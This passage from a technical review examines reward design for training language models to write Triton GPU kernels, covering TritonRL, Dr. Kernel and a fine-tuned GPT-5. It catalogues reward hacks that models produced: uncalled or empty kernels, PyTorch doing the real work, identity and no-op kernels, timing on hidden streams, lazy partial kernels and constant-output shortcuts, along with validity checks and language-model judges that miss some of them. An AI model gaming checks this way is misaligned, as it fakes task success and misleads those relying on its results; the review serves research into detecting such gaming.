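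The means hold up this well because a few very large speedups dominate them. On the A100, the ten fastest of the 250 solutions contribute 43% of the total speedup, and the other 240 average about 1.86. Outliers affect the H100 mean even more. It is 2.39 in one version and 3.85 in the other, while the median is 1.32 in both. The fastest solution behind the higher mean has a speedup of 368, and leaving it out lowers that mean to 2.39, so a single task could explain the entire difference between the two versions.

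The fastest solution on the A100, with a speedup of 120, doesn't involve an exploit either. Its task runs a 3D convolution and other steps, then limits the result to at most 0 and afterwards to at least 0, so the output is always 0. The generated program checks for this setting, skips the computation and returns zeros that it prepared in advance. Li and colleagues present this as an impressive discovery, while Lange and colleagues excluded a similar case, the softmax of a single number, as a fault in the benchmark. The program is correct for every input, so neither a better timer nor more test inputs would change its reward. Under raw speedup, that reward equals the combined reward of 80 kernels that each make a real computation 1.5 times as fast.

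## October 2025 to February 2026: TritonRL adds a validity check and caps speedup at 2

AutoTriton's reward accepted an empty function as a Triton kernel, and CUDA-L1's first harness reported huge speedups when its timer missed work. TritonRL, an 8-billion-parameter model developed mainly at Amazon Web Services, uses a much stricter test for real kernels and limits the reward for speed. Woo and colleagues published the first version in October 2025 and added the limit in a February 2026 revision. A conference version later that year tested the design in more detail.

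Training had the same two stages as AutoTriton's. Qwen3-8B, a general reasoning model, first learned to imitate about 60,000 examples of reasoning and Triton code from a larger model, either DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. GRPO then trained it on tasks from KernelBook, a collection of PyTorch programs from GitHub. Kevin and CUDA-L1 had trained on KernelBench itself, so their scores partly reflect familiarity with the tasks. Woo and colleagues checked KernelBook for this problem and found that at most 1% of KernelBench tasks at any level closely matched its reference code.

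### Both rewards depend on validity

TritonRL calculates two rewards for each answer:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = V\,C, \qquad R_{\text{speedup}} = V\,C\,\min(s, 2)$$

$V$, $C$ and $s$ are again validity, correctness and speedup. A valid, correct kernel earns rewards of 1 and 0.5 if it runs at half PyTorch's speed, and 1 and 2 if it runs at three times PyTorch's speed, because speedup is capped at 2. The two rewards apply to different parts of the model's response, as a later subsection explains.

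The speedup reward in the October version had no cap. That version also defined speedup as kernel runtime divided by reference runtime, which is inverted and would reward slow kernels if the code followed it. This is almost certainly a typo, because the text describes the score as an improvement in execution time and later versions correct the fraction.

Multiplying by $V$ works differently from adding a bonus for valid code. The following table compares the speedup reward with two made-up alternatives that add a bonus for passing the check to $C\min(s,2)$:

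| Program | Bonus of 0.5 | Bonus of 2.5 | Multiplied by $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triton kernel, correct, speedup 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Triton kernel, wrong output | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| PyTorch does the work, kernel never called, speedup 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| PyTorch does the work on a hidden stream, apparent speedup 50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

With the small bonus, both fakes score higher than the slow genuine kernel because their speed makes up for the bonus they lose by failing the check. A bonus of 2.5 is large enough to prevent this, but then a kernel with wrong output gets nearly as much reward as a correct one. Multiplying the reward by the check's result avoids both problems. Kevin's text rules and AutoTriton's Triton rule also set the whole reward to zero, so TritonRL improves on them in what it checks for.

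### What the validity check examines

The check combines fixed rules with a judgement by Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a much larger language model:

| Part of the check | Requirement | Earlier exploit that it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax rule | The code parses and has a function marked "@triton.jit" | Plain copy of the PyTorch program |
| Call rule | The program calls its Triton kernel | Empty or unused kernel, as in AutoTriton |
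| PyTorch rule | The program doesn't rely on PyTorch modules or operators such as @ for the main computation | Convolution left in PyTorch, as in Kevin's and AutoTriton's training |
| Language model judge | The kernel really carries out the task | Kernel that only copies data, or returns fixed values |

One of the paper's examples shows why the call rule isn't enough. The program multiplies two matrices with Python's @ operator, then passes the result to a Triton kernel that copies it. The kernel has the right marker and the program calls it, but PyTorch does all the useful work, so the program fails the PyTorch rule.

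Another example, a kernel for GroupNorm, contains no forbidden PyTorch operation. GroupNorm rescales groups of numbers to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but this kernel loads each number, squares it, ignores the square and stores the original. If the test inputs come from a standard normal distribution, they already have roughly the right mean and spread, so the kernel could pass an output comparison with a tolerance of 10⁻². A judge can detect this because the code never calculates a mean, which GroupNorm requires.

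Woo and colleagues publish the judge's instructions, which contain five rules. All the core computation must be in Triton. The kernel can't just copy its input or add zero to it, and it can't skip a necessary step, such as computing the variance in a normalisation. The operation must be one that a custom kernel could plausibly speed up, and the kernel must use the GPU's parallelism.

None of these five rules covers timing. A genuine Triton kernel that runs on a stream the timer ignores would satisfy all of them, and one that caches its results might too. The judge could still object to such code, but it isn't instructed to look for it. CUDA-L1's problems show that this gap matters, though the cap on speedup limits how much reward such a kernel can earn.

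The last two rules could also reject legitimate kernels. Whether an operation offers room for improvement depends on the task, so a strict reading would invalidate every answer to some simple tasks. This doesn't seem to have happened often, since TritonRL produced at least one valid program for every Level 1 task within ten tries. Under the parallelism rule, a correct kernel that uses the GPU badly may be ruled invalid and earn nothing, when it would normally earn a small speedup reward.

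The check is also strict about PyTorch. In one invalid program from TritonRL's training, a Triton kernel handles two linear layers, but PyTorch handles the batched matrix multiplication between them. The program gets zero, the same as one with no Triton, so training can't reward the model for moving from one kernel to two if the task needs three.

The judge seems fairly accurate. Woo and colleagues compared it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had no role in training, and found false positive and false negative rates of 2.0% each. Both rates were in single digits when they compared it with human experts, but the experts labelled only 22 kernels, so one or two mistakes more or less would change the rates a lot.

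A low error rate on a sample isn't quite enough for a training reward, because training favours code that the judge wrongly accepts. If TritonRL had learned to exploit Qwen's errors, its score should drop under a different judge. The team rejudged Level 1 with Opus 4.5, and correctness changed by only 1 to 3 points. That is good evidence against an exploit specific to Qwen, though both models could still wrongly accept the same code.

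### Fine-tuning had made other models' code less valid

Woo and colleagues used the check to audit two other Triton models, AutoTriton and KernelLLM. They had each model and its base model generate ten programs for each of the 100 Level 1 tasks. Functionally invalid programs contain a Triton kernel but don't do the real work in it. Both fine-tuned models produced more of these than their base models did, while TritonRL produced far fewer than its own base model, Qwen3-8B.

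For AutoTriton, the problem is clearest on Level 2. Its base model, Seed-Coder, wrote at least one valid program in ten tries for 49% of the tasks, but AutoTriton did so for only 11%. Seed-Coder trained with TritonRL's method reached 86%. On Level 1, that model and AutoTriton were much closer, with 61% and 57% correct, so the stricter training made the most difference on tasks where PyTorch can do part of the computation.

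AutoTriton's reward may not explain all of this, because a model can also learn this behavior from its training data. KernelLLM, which is based on Llama 3.1 8B, was trained without reinforcement learning. It learned by imitating KernelBook's Triton programs, which come from PyTorch's compiler. In one of them, the compiler leaves the convolution to an existing library and generates a Triton kernel that only adds the bias. That's sensible for a compiler, but a model that imitates it learns to do the easy part in Triton and leave the hard part to the library.

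AutoTriton's fine-tuning data also included compiler output. The audit compares only the base models with the finished ones, so it can't show how much of the invalid code came from imitation and how much from the reward. For TritonRL, Woo and colleagues kept KernelBook's tasks but replaced its Triton answers with new ones written by a larger model.

### Correctness with and without the check

The conference version reports how many tasks each model solved in ten tries, both with the full validity check and without the functionality test. "Imitation only" means the model before reinforcement learning, and the name in brackets is the model it imitated.

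| Model | Level 1, with check | Level 1, without | Level 2, with check | Level 2, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 25% | 0% | 56% |
| KernelLLM | 20% | 34% | 0% | 4% |
| AutoTriton | 57% | 87% | 1% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 74% | 14% | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 | 63% | 73% | 14% | 65% |
| Imitation only (DeepSeek-R1) | 54% | 60% | 13% | 67% |
| TritonRL (DeepSeek-R1) | 78% | 81% | 23% | 77% |
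| Imitation only (GPT-OSS) | 64% | 73% | 13% | 25% |
| TritonRL (GPT-OSS, varied input sizes) | 88% | 88% | 28% | 37% |

On Level 1, AutoTriton loses 30 points under the validity check and TritonRL at most 3. Woo and colleagues take this as a sign that their model writes genuine kernels without shortcuts, which is a fair reading for Level 1. On Level 2, however, the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's examples loses 54 points, the same as before reinforcement learning. The version trained on GPT-OSS's examples lost only 12 points before reinforcement learning. So on Level 2, the choice of training examples seems to have done more to prevent shortcuts than the reward did.

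Reinforcement learning did raise the share of Level 2 tasks the model solved properly, from 13% to 23% in one case and to 28% in the other. But GRPO trained the model only on single operations, so the model may not have learned that it must replace every step of a longer sequence.

The evaluation prompt makes the Level 2 comparison somewhat unfair. Like KernelBench's original prompt, it lets the model leave some operators to PyTorch, which the validity check then treats as cheating. Under the check, the Level 2 scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 fall about as much as TritonRL's, although neither model was trained on these rewards, which could encourage such shortcuts. Some of their "invalid" programs were probably reasonable answers to the prompt. TritonRL's training prompt told it to replace as many operators as possible, so it had at least some training toward the stricter standard. Even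 allowing for the prompt, AutoTriton's 94% on Level 2 is not a good measure of Triton skill.

A strict check also makes training on hard tasks less productive. Before reinforcement learning, the DeepSeek-R1 version solved only 4% of Level 2 tasks on its first try under the check. At that rate, about half of all groups of 16 answers would earn no reward, assuming the answers are independent. This fits the team's finding that training only on Level 2 tasks gave 16% correctness on Level 2, while training only on Level 1 tasks gave 23%. The team also suspects that the cause is too few rewards on Level 2.

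The version with varied input sizes guards against code that works for only one size. KernelBook's tasks normally have fixed inputs, often as small as 4 × 4 × 4 × 4. GPT-OSS rewrote the input functions so that each call picks a new random size. After this change, Level 1 correctness rose from 76% to 88% for the GPT-OSS version but stayed at 78% for the DeepSeek-R1 version.

### Separate rewards for planning and code

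TritonRL's response has two parts, a long stretch of reasoning, which Woo and colleagues call the plan, and the Triton code. The plan's tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time) receive the speedup reward, and the code's tokens receive the correctness reward. The training objective adds the two parts with a smaller weight on the plan:

$$J = \alpha J_{\text{plan}} + J_{\text{code}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

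Within each part, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean. Unlike the version of GRPO in the earlier examples, TritonRL's formula does not divide by the standard deviation. Here is a small made-up group of four answers:

| Answer | Speedup reward | Plan's advantage | Correctness reward | Code's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, speedup 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correct, speedup 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
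| Good plan, indexing error in the code | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| PyTorch does the work | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The top row shows why the reward is split between plan and code. The kernel is slow but correct, so training slightly discourages the plan but still reinforces the code. If the speedup reward applied to both parts, the code would also get −0.1, even though it may implement a poor plan perfectly. Woo and colleagues consider this unfair, and harmful for a small model that needs as many examples of working Triton as possible.

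The split is also meant to protect good plans from bad code, but it doesn't. In the third row, the plan gets −0.5 because the speedup reward is zero whenever the output is wrong. The small $\alpha$ reduces this penalty, but it also reduces the reward for good plans by the same factor.

In the conference version, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 gives the plan and the code roughly equal total weight. Both terms are divided by the length of the whole response, and the plan makes up 88% to 93% of that length. If the plan is 90%, its total weight is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the code's is 0.1. Without $\alpha$, the plan would outweigh the code by nine to one. The October formula instead averaged the plan's term over the plan's own length. If it averaged the code's term the same way, the same $\alpha$ would have given the plan only a tenth of the code's total weight.

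Tests with other values of $\alpha$ show how much the speed reward contributes. At $\alpha = 0$, the plan's reward has no effect, so the model trains on correctness alone. Its Level 1 correctness still rose from 54% after imitation to 72%, and the share of tasks on which it beat PyTorch rose from 28% to 32%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the figures were 78% and 36%, so training on correctness alone produced most of the gain in correctness and about half the gain in tasks that beat PyTorch. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 gave 71% and 31%, slightly worse than $\alpha = 0$.

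### One reward or two?

The team compared its split with a single reward for the whole response:

$$r = \beta R_{\text{correct}} + (1 - \beta) R_{\text{speedup}}$$

At $\beta = 1$, only correctness counts, as in AutoTriton. At $\beta = 0$, only speedup counts. Kevin's formula, with 0.3 for correctness and 1 for each unit of speedup, has the same proportions as a $\beta$ of about 0.23. All these runs used TritonRL's validity check, so they don't reproduce the earlier projects. Each cell gives the share of Level 1 tasks solved, then the share on which the kernel was faster than PyTorch, then the share on which it was more than twice as fast, all within ten tries:

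| Reward | October 2025 | 2026 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Split between plan and code | 56%, 5%, 1% | 78%, 36%, 13% |
| Single, $\beta = 0$ | 47%, 3%, 1% | 65%, 33%, 15% |
| Single, $\beta = 0.3$ | 38%, 2%, 1% | 68%, 29%, 14% |
| Single, $\beta = 0.5$ | 43%, 3%, 1% | 68%, 35%, 13% |
| Single, $\beta = 0.7$ | 40%, 1%, 1% | 70%, 34%, 12% |
| Single, $\beta = 0.9$ | – | 75%, 31%, 11% |
| Single, $\beta = 1$ | 38%, 2%, 1% | 70%, 35%, 12% |

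The split reward solved the most tasks in both versions, and it also produced the most kernels faster than PyTorch. But two of the single rewards produced more kernels above a speedup of 2, so Woo and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the split reward beat all the single rewards on speedup. Its lead in correctness over the best single reward shrank from 9 points in October to 3 in 2026.

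The single rewards changed order, with speed alone giving the highest correctness of the five in October and the lowest of the six in 2026. Each row reflects only one training run, so differences of a few points between values of $\beta$ may mean little.

The two columns aren't directly comparable either. AutoTriton, which the team tested but didn't retrain, beat PyTorch on 2% of Level 1 tasks in October and on 25% in 2026. The test conditions must have changed, so TritonRL's jump from 5% to 36% doesn't measure an improvement in the model.

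The comparison also changes two things at once. In the single-reward runs, plan tokens have the same weight as code tokens, while the split uses $\alpha = 0.1$. A further experiment kept $\alpha$ at 0.1 and tried all four ways of assigning the two rewards:

| Plan's reward | Code's reward | Level 1: correct, faster than PyTorch | Level 2: correct, faster than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup | Correctness | 78%, 36% | 23%, 12% |
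| Speedup | Speedup | 78%, 33% | 14%, 10% |
| Correctness | Speedup | 77%, 35% | 20%, 12% |
| Correctness | Correctness | 69%, 31% | 12%, 8% |

With speedup as the only reward, reducing the plan's weight raised Level 1 correctness from 65% to 78%, the same as with the split. On single operations, the benefit may therefore come largely from the weighting rather than from having two rewards. The Level 2 results support two rewards more strongly, with 23% correctness for the split and 14% for the single reward.

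The third row, which swaps the two rewards, fits the team's explanation less well. If judging code by a speedup that depends on the plan harms the model, this arrangement should do badly, but it came second on Level 2 and within a point of the best on Level 1. It produced fewer valid programs on Level 2 (54% against 63%), so TritonRL's arrangement still looks like the best of the four. However, the results are stronger evidence for using both rewards than for any particular assignment.

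### What the cap gives up

Woo and colleagues cap the speedup at 2 to keep extreme values from destabilising training. Because TritonRL doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, the cap directly limits their size. Suppose 15 valid kernels match PyTorch's speed and one is ten times as fast. Without the cap, the fast kernel's plan would have an advantage of 8.44 and the others −0.56. With the cap, they would have 0.94 and −0.06. Under ordinary GRPO, the fast kernel's plan would have an advantage of 3.87 with or without the cap.

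Because of the cap, a kernel earns no extra reward for a speedup above 2. If one kernel in a group of 16 is twice as fast as PyTorch, another is ten times as fast and the other 14 fail, the plans for the two successful kernels both have an advantage of 1.75. If all 16 kernels are at least twice as fast, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group about which kernel is best.

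That loss is probably small on KernelBench for a model of this size. The DeepSeek-R1 version exceeded a speedup of 2 on 8% of Level 1 tasks in a single attempt and on no Level 2 tasks. The cap would matter much more for a stronger model, or for tasks where fusing many operations can save most of the runtime.

Woo and colleagues present three kernels with speedups of 3, 4 and 11, all of which would receive 2 under their own reward. The speedup of 11 is on the diagonal matrix task, whose reference is needlessly slow. The cap is useful for such a task because a large speedup reflects the slow reference more than the quality of the kernel. But a kernel that reached 11 through a better algorithm would also receive 2.

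The team publishes no comparison with a higher cap, so there is little evidence for choosing 2 in particular. The cap also didn't make training on speed alone fully stable, since the single-reward run with $\beta = 0$ still fluctuated more than training with the split reward.

It's also unclear how well the speedup reward measured good kernel design during training. A 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 input contains only 256 numbers, so the runtime is mostly launch time. The Kevin team had enlarged its inputs because of this problem. In the published example of TritonRL's varied sizes, no dimension exceeds 10, so an input has at most 10,000 numbers, which is still very small for a GPU. The model could earn the maximum speedup reward of 2 by launching fewer kernels, without learning how to make a large matrix multiplication faster.

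TritonRL rewards the plan and the code separately, so valid, correct code that runs at a tenth of PyTorch's speed still earns the full code reward of 1, and only the plan's reward is lower. *Dr. Kernel* calls this preference for easy correctness over useful speed "lazy optimization" and treats it as a separate problem from reward hacking.

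## February 2026: Dr. Kernel targets kernels that run but save no time

A model can still collect reward with a correct kernel that replaces only a trivial operation, even when copied PyTorch code and uncalled kernels earn nothing. *Dr. Kernel*, by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, TikTok and other institutions, calls this lazy optimization. In its example, the model writes a Triton kernel for a sum over channels and leaves all the other operations to PyTorch, so the program takes about as long as before.

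The partial fusion in Kevin's training was similar, and the Kevin team gave it zero reward. The Dr. Kernel team treats such code as correct but not very useful, and tries to give more ambitious kernels a higher reward.

When the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model and tested it on KernelBench Level 2, the share of kernels at least as fast as PyTorch kept rising, but the share at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 training steps. In the team's tests, AutoTriton had a similar gap, with 30.6% of its kernels reaching PyTorch's speed and only 9.2% reaching 1.2 times that speed.

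### Why a kernel that saves nothing still pays

The team's initial reward was

$$R = C + C\min(s, 3)$$

This is Kevin's formula with a correctness bonus of 1 instead of 0.3 and a cap of 3 on speedup. The cap limits the effect of timing errors on the reward, and the team says current models rarely exceed a speedup of 3.

A lazy kernel with a speedup of 1.02 earns a reward of 2.02, and an ambitious one with a speedup of 1.5 earns 2.5. The lazy kernel is also much easier to get right. If the model succeeds with it 90% of the time, it earns 1.82 on average, and the ambitious kernel has to be correct 73% of the time to match that. Without the correctness bonus, the ambitious kernel would still have to be correct 61% of the time, because matching PyTorch's speed would earn two thirds as much as a speedup of 1.5.

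### KernelGYM records which kernels run

The team also built a harness called KernelGYM. It runs one evaluation at a time on each GPU so that programs don't disturb each other's timing, and it starts each evaluation in a fresh process so that a crash doesn't affect the next one.

To catch hacks, KernelGYM hooks into Triton's kernel-launch code and records every kernel that starts. It runs each program in PyTorch's training and evaluation modes and marks the program as incorrect if it launches no Triton kernel "in either mode". It is unclear from this wording whether a program passes if it launches its kernel in only one mode. The team added the two-mode check because of a program that defined a LayerNorm kernel, never called it, and skipped the real computation in training mode, PyTorch's default.

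*Dr. Kernel* criticises TritonRL's language model judge as imprecise. A launch record shows more reliably whether a kernel ran, but it doesn't show what the kernel did. A program passes the launch check even if PyTorch does all the computation and a Triton kernel only copies the result.

The check still made a large difference. Without it, the 8-billion-parameter model stopped improving after about 50 steps. As the team trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the check, the share of hacked answers on Level 2 fell from about 20% to 3%. On Level 1, the finished model hacked in 1.7% of cases, compared with around 10% for AutoTriton. If these hacking rates rely on the launch record alone, they don't count programs that launch a useless kernel.

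### Paying for a share of the GPU time

To discourage lazy optimization, the team added a term for how much of the program's GPU time its custom kernels account for:

$$R = C + C\min(s, 3) + C\,PR, \qquad PR = \frac{T_{\text{generated}}}{T_{\text{total}}}$$

$T_{\text{generated}}$ is the time the GPU spends in the model's own kernels, and $T_{\text{total}}$ is the time it spends on the whole program. The ratio $PR$, which a profiler measures, lies between 0 and 1, so the maximum reward is 5.

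The team publishes profiles of two programs. In the lazy one, the custom kernel takes 0.014% of the GPU time, so $PR$ is 0.00014. (One caption gives 0.0014, which is a slip.) If the program used 10 milliseconds of GPU time, that kernel would run for 1.4 microseconds, and even an infinitely fast version would save nothing noticeable. In the other program, the model moved most of the operations into Triton, and its kernels take 86.15% of the time. The profiles in the text come without exact speedups, so the ones below are assumed:

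| Program | $PR$ | Assumed speedup | Reward without $PR$ | Reward with $PR$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom kernel for a trivial sum | 0.00014 | 1.02 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Most operations in custom kernels | 0.8615 | 1.3 | 2.30 | 3.16 |

The profiling term quadruples the gap between the two rewards. If the model gets the lazy kernel right 90% of the time, the better program now has to be correct 58% of the time to match its average reward, down from 79%.

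The better program still leaves a convolution to PyTorch, so a strict validity check would probably give it no reward. A profiling term can instead reward a model for moving from one custom kernel to two on a task that needs three. Some later projects kept the strict approach. The prompt in *MusaCoder* (2026), for example, requires "total conversion" and forbids PyTorch's standard compute functions in the main method.

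### Discarding samples with little custom work

The profiling term leaves the lazy kernel's own reward at 2.02, so training would still reinforce it if the other answers failed. The team therefore also filters the training samples, keeping each one with probability

$$p = \text{clip}\left(\frac{PR - 0.3}{0.1},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

The filter discards every sample in which custom kernels take less than 30% of the GPU time, keeps half of those at 35%, and keeps all of those at 40% or more. Training therefore can't reinforce the lazy kernel, even if it is the only correct answer in its group. *Dr. Kernel* doesn't specify what ratio a failed program gets, so it's unclear whether the filter also removes failures.

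The team also changed how it calculates advantages. Its method, TRLOO, subtracts the average for the other answers to the same task at the same turn, and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the earlier GRPO examples, that division cancelled out the size of the reward when only one answer succeeded. Under TRLOO, on a single turn, the lazy program's advantage would be 2.02 and the better program's 3.16, so the profiling term matters even with only one success.

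Training uses up to three turns, and each turn's return is the undiscounted sum of its own reward and all later ones. If the first two attempts fail and the third earns 3.16, the first attempt has a return of 3.16, compared with 0.51 under Kevin's discount factor of 0.4. But submitting the lazy kernel three times would give the first turn a return of 6.06, so training would still favor repeating the lazy kernel over failing twice and then succeeding, unless the filter removes the lazy samples.

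### What the ablations show

The team first suspected that unstable training caused the plateau in speed. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the model assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, which can destabilise training. Rejecting samples with too large a mismatch steadied training but didn't raise the share of kernels with a speedup above 1.2. That share rose substantially only after the team added the profiling term and the filter.

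A version of the filter with a hard cutoff at 30% did worse than the gradual one but better than no profiling. The team publishes these comparisons mostly as curves, so the profiling term's contribution is hard to quantify.

The comparison between TRLOO and GRPO is harder to interpret. GRPO stopped improving after roughly 200 of the 300 steps, but the paper's formula for GRPO, like its formula for TRLOO, leaves out the standard deviation. With 16 valid answers, the two methods' advantages therefore differ only by a factor of 16/15, which seems too small to explain the plateau. The factor is larger when few answers remain valid in later turns, and reaches 2 when only two do.

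Removing credit for later turns substantially lowered the quality of the first attempt, which supports rewarding early work for what it leads to.

### Results on Level 2

Before reinforcement learning, the models learned to imitate 8,000 five-turn examples by GPT-5. The team then tested them with eight samples per task and up to three turns, counting hacked answers as incorrect. The table shows the percentage of Level 2 kernels that reached each speedup:

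| Model | At least 1 | At least 1.2 | At least 1.5 | At least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B after imitation only | 8.8 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Dr. Kernel-8B | 46.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Dr. Kernel-14B | 49.2 | 25.6 | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 50.0 | 26.7 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 46.7 | 28.6 | 13.1 | 3.0 |
| Dr. Kernel-14B, more turns, last turn | 59.8 | 31.6 | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| Dr. Kernel-14B, more turns, best turn | 80.9 | 47.8 | 23.6 | 12.5 |

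In the paper's headline result, 31.6% of Dr. Kernel-14B's kernels were at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch, compared with 26.7% for Claude-4.5-Sonnet and 28.6% for GPT-5. To reach that figure, the model needed more turns than it had in training, with its four highest-scoring earlier attempts in the prompt. With the usual three turns, it reached 25.6%, slightly below both other models.

Choosing the best turn raises the figure to 47.8%. That's a realistic way to use the model, since a harness can time every attempt, but the table's results for GPT-5 and Claude include neither the extra turns nor selection of the best turn. The result is still impressive for a 14-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't show that Dr. Kernel-14B writes better kernels than GPT-5 under equal conditions.

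Lazy optimization also persists. Among the 8-billion-parameter model's kernels that at least matched PyTorch's speed, the share that reached 1.2 times that speed fell from 64% after imitation alone to 43% after reinforcement learning. The model produces many more useful kernels after reinforcement learning, but the number of marginal ones grew even faster.

The gains were smaller when the team repeated the tests against torch.compile, PyTorch's compiler, which fuses many operations automatically. On Level 2, 23.5% of Dr. Kernel-14B's kernels were at least as fast as torch.compile, but only 1.9% were at least 1.2 times as fast. GPT-5's figures were 22.1% and 3.6%. Much of the speedup over ordinary PyTorch therefore probably came from fusion that a compiler could have done.

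*daVinci-kernel* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward to train a model that also collects optimization techniques in a library. In a reproduction of Dr. Kernel-14B for comparison, 58.5% of the Level 2 kernels matched PyTorch's speed, more than in the original paper, but only 18.1% were at least 1.2 times as fast. That is 31% of the kernels that matched PyTorch, about the same as for AutoTriton, whose reward ignored speed. Fu and colleagues don't explain why their results differ from the original ones, but the difference suggests that the profiling term doesn't reliably prevent lazy optimization.

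### Six hacks from a fine-tuned GPT-5

A company called Makora ran into related problems when it trained a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5, to write Triton. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, also from February 2026, gives wrong programs zero and correct ones

$$R = \sigma(1 + s - 1.8), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $s$ is the speedup over TorchInductor, the default compiler behind torch.compile. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so it works as a smooth cap. A correct kernel earns 0.31 if it is extremely slow, 0.55 if it matches the compiler's speed, 0.77 if it is twice as fast, and 0.985 if it is five times as fast.

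The team found six types of hack during training and used two defences against them. A reachability analysis parses the program and follows references from the main class to check whether they lead to at least one kernel. If they don't, the reward is zero. GPT-5 then judges the remaining programs, using a prompt that lists the known hacks and includes a label for new ones. The paper doesn't specify the reward for programs GPT-5 rejects, though it is presumably also zero.

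The table below applies the published rules of the reachability analysis and of KernelGYM's launch record to the six hacks. It assumes that the program has no other kernel. Neither team ran this comparison.

| Hack | What the program does | Reachability analysis | Launch record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls PyTorch's own operator | Catches it | Catches it |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel but never calls it | Catches it | Catches it |
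| Ghost optimization | Puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | Misses it | Catches it |
| Identity kernel | Lets PyTorch do the work, then copies the result | Misses it | Misses it |
| No-op kernel | Adds zeros or multiplies by ones | Misses it | Misses it |
| Unused output | Runs a kernel and ignores its result | Misses it | Misses it |

Makora therefore relies on the judge for four of the six hacks. The paper doesn't report the judge's error rate or how often each hack occurred. Since GPT-5 is judging a fine-tuned version of itself, the two may share blind spots. TritonRL's team had at least tested its judge against a different model.

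If the judge misses an identity kernel that runs at 0.9 times the compiler's speed, the program earns a reward of 0.52. A genuine kernel with a speedup of 1.5 earns 0.67, which is only slightly more, though it is much harder to write. The reward has no term for lazy optimization either. Using a compiler as the baseline helps a little, because a program that leaves most operations to ordinary PyTorch will often be slower than the compiled reference. But the reward curve is so flat that a drop in speedup from 1 to 0.77 lowers the reward by only 0.06.

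Training improved correctness much more than speed. With one attempt per task, the share of correct kernels rose from 43.7% to 77.0%, and the share that beat TorchInductor rose from 14.8% to 21.8%. Among correct kernels, the share that beat TorchInductor fell from 34% to 28%. The team says its reward was "not strongly optimized for speedup" and that the trained model solved harder tasks, where large speedups are less likely. The team also built a profiler tool for the model but left testing it to future work.

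### Could slow code earn the profiling reward?

A reward for occupying GPU time could encourage slow kernels. *Dr. Kernel* argues that it won't, because $PR$ can't exceed 1 and the speedup term therefore dominates. This argument holds for only some kinds of slow code.

Suppose the reference takes 1 unit of time, the new program spends $u$ in PyTorch operations and $k$ in custom kernels, and GPU time equals the measured runtime. As long as the speedup is below 3, the two terms add up to

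$$s + PR = \frac{1}{u + k} + \frac{k}{u + k} = \frac{1 + k}{u + k}$$

The claim is right when $u$ is less than 1, because this sum then falls as $k$ grows, so making a kernel slower always lowers the reward.

If PyTorch still does all the work, $u$ is 1 and the sum is exactly 1 for any $k$, so adding a useless kernel leaves the reward at 2 however long the kernel runs. The filter favors a longer-running kernel. One that runs for two thirds as long as the reference brings $PR$ to 0.4, and the filter always keeps the sample. The program would run at 0.6 times PyTorch's speed and still receive a reward of 2.

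Replacing a fast library operation with slow custom code can even raise the reward. In this made-up task, the reference takes 10 milliseconds, half of it for a convolution:

| Program | Time | Speedup | $PR$ | Reward without $PR$ | Reward with $PR$ | Chance of being kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch convolution (5 ms), fast kernel for the rest (1 ms) | 6 ms | 1.67 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 2.83 | 0% |
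| PyTorch convolution (5 ms), slower kernel for the rest (4 ms) | 9 ms | 1.11 | 0.44 | 2.11 | 2.56 | 100% |
| Custom convolution (11 ms), slower kernel for the rest (4 ms) | 15 ms | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 100% |

The program in the bottom row is much slower than PyTorch, yet it earns more than the one above it, which is 11% faster. Worse, the filter always discards the fastest program, because a kernel that finishes quickly takes up little of the remaining time. $PR$ measures how much time a kernel uses, and once the kernel is good, that differs from how much time it saves.

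All of this is inference from the formulas. The Dr. Kernel team doesn't report any model writing slow code to gain coverage. The team did see the model attempt convolutions in Triton during training, but the model couldn't match cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for such operations, and focused on fusing the other steps. A custom convolution is also more likely to give wrong output, which earns no reward.

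The library of techniques that Fu and colleagues describe is consistent with this. Several of the techniques leave convolutions to NVIDIA's libraries and fuse only the simpler operations that follow. But a new technique is added only if it produces a verified speedup of at least 1.2x, so the library would probably exclude slow convolutions whatever the reward encouraged.

A different weakness showed up on a Level 2 task that runs a convolution and a normalisation but always outputs 0, like the task on which CUDA-L1 reached a speedup of 120. With help from its library, Fu and colleagues' model skipped both operations and used a custom kernel to write zeros. Five of eight samples reached a speedup of 2. The reproduced Dr. Kernel still ran both operations before overwriting their result with a constant, for a speedup of 1.07.

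Fu and colleagues don't report profiling ratios for these programs. But the kernel that writes zeros does nearly all the GPU work that remains, so its ratio should be close to 1 and its reward close to 4. The profiling term would be almost at its maximum for a program that skips the whole computation. Makora's team dealt with such cases by removing from its version of KernelBench any task that a kernel could solve by filling in a constant.

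## February to July 2026: step, logarithmic and capped rewards replace raw speedup

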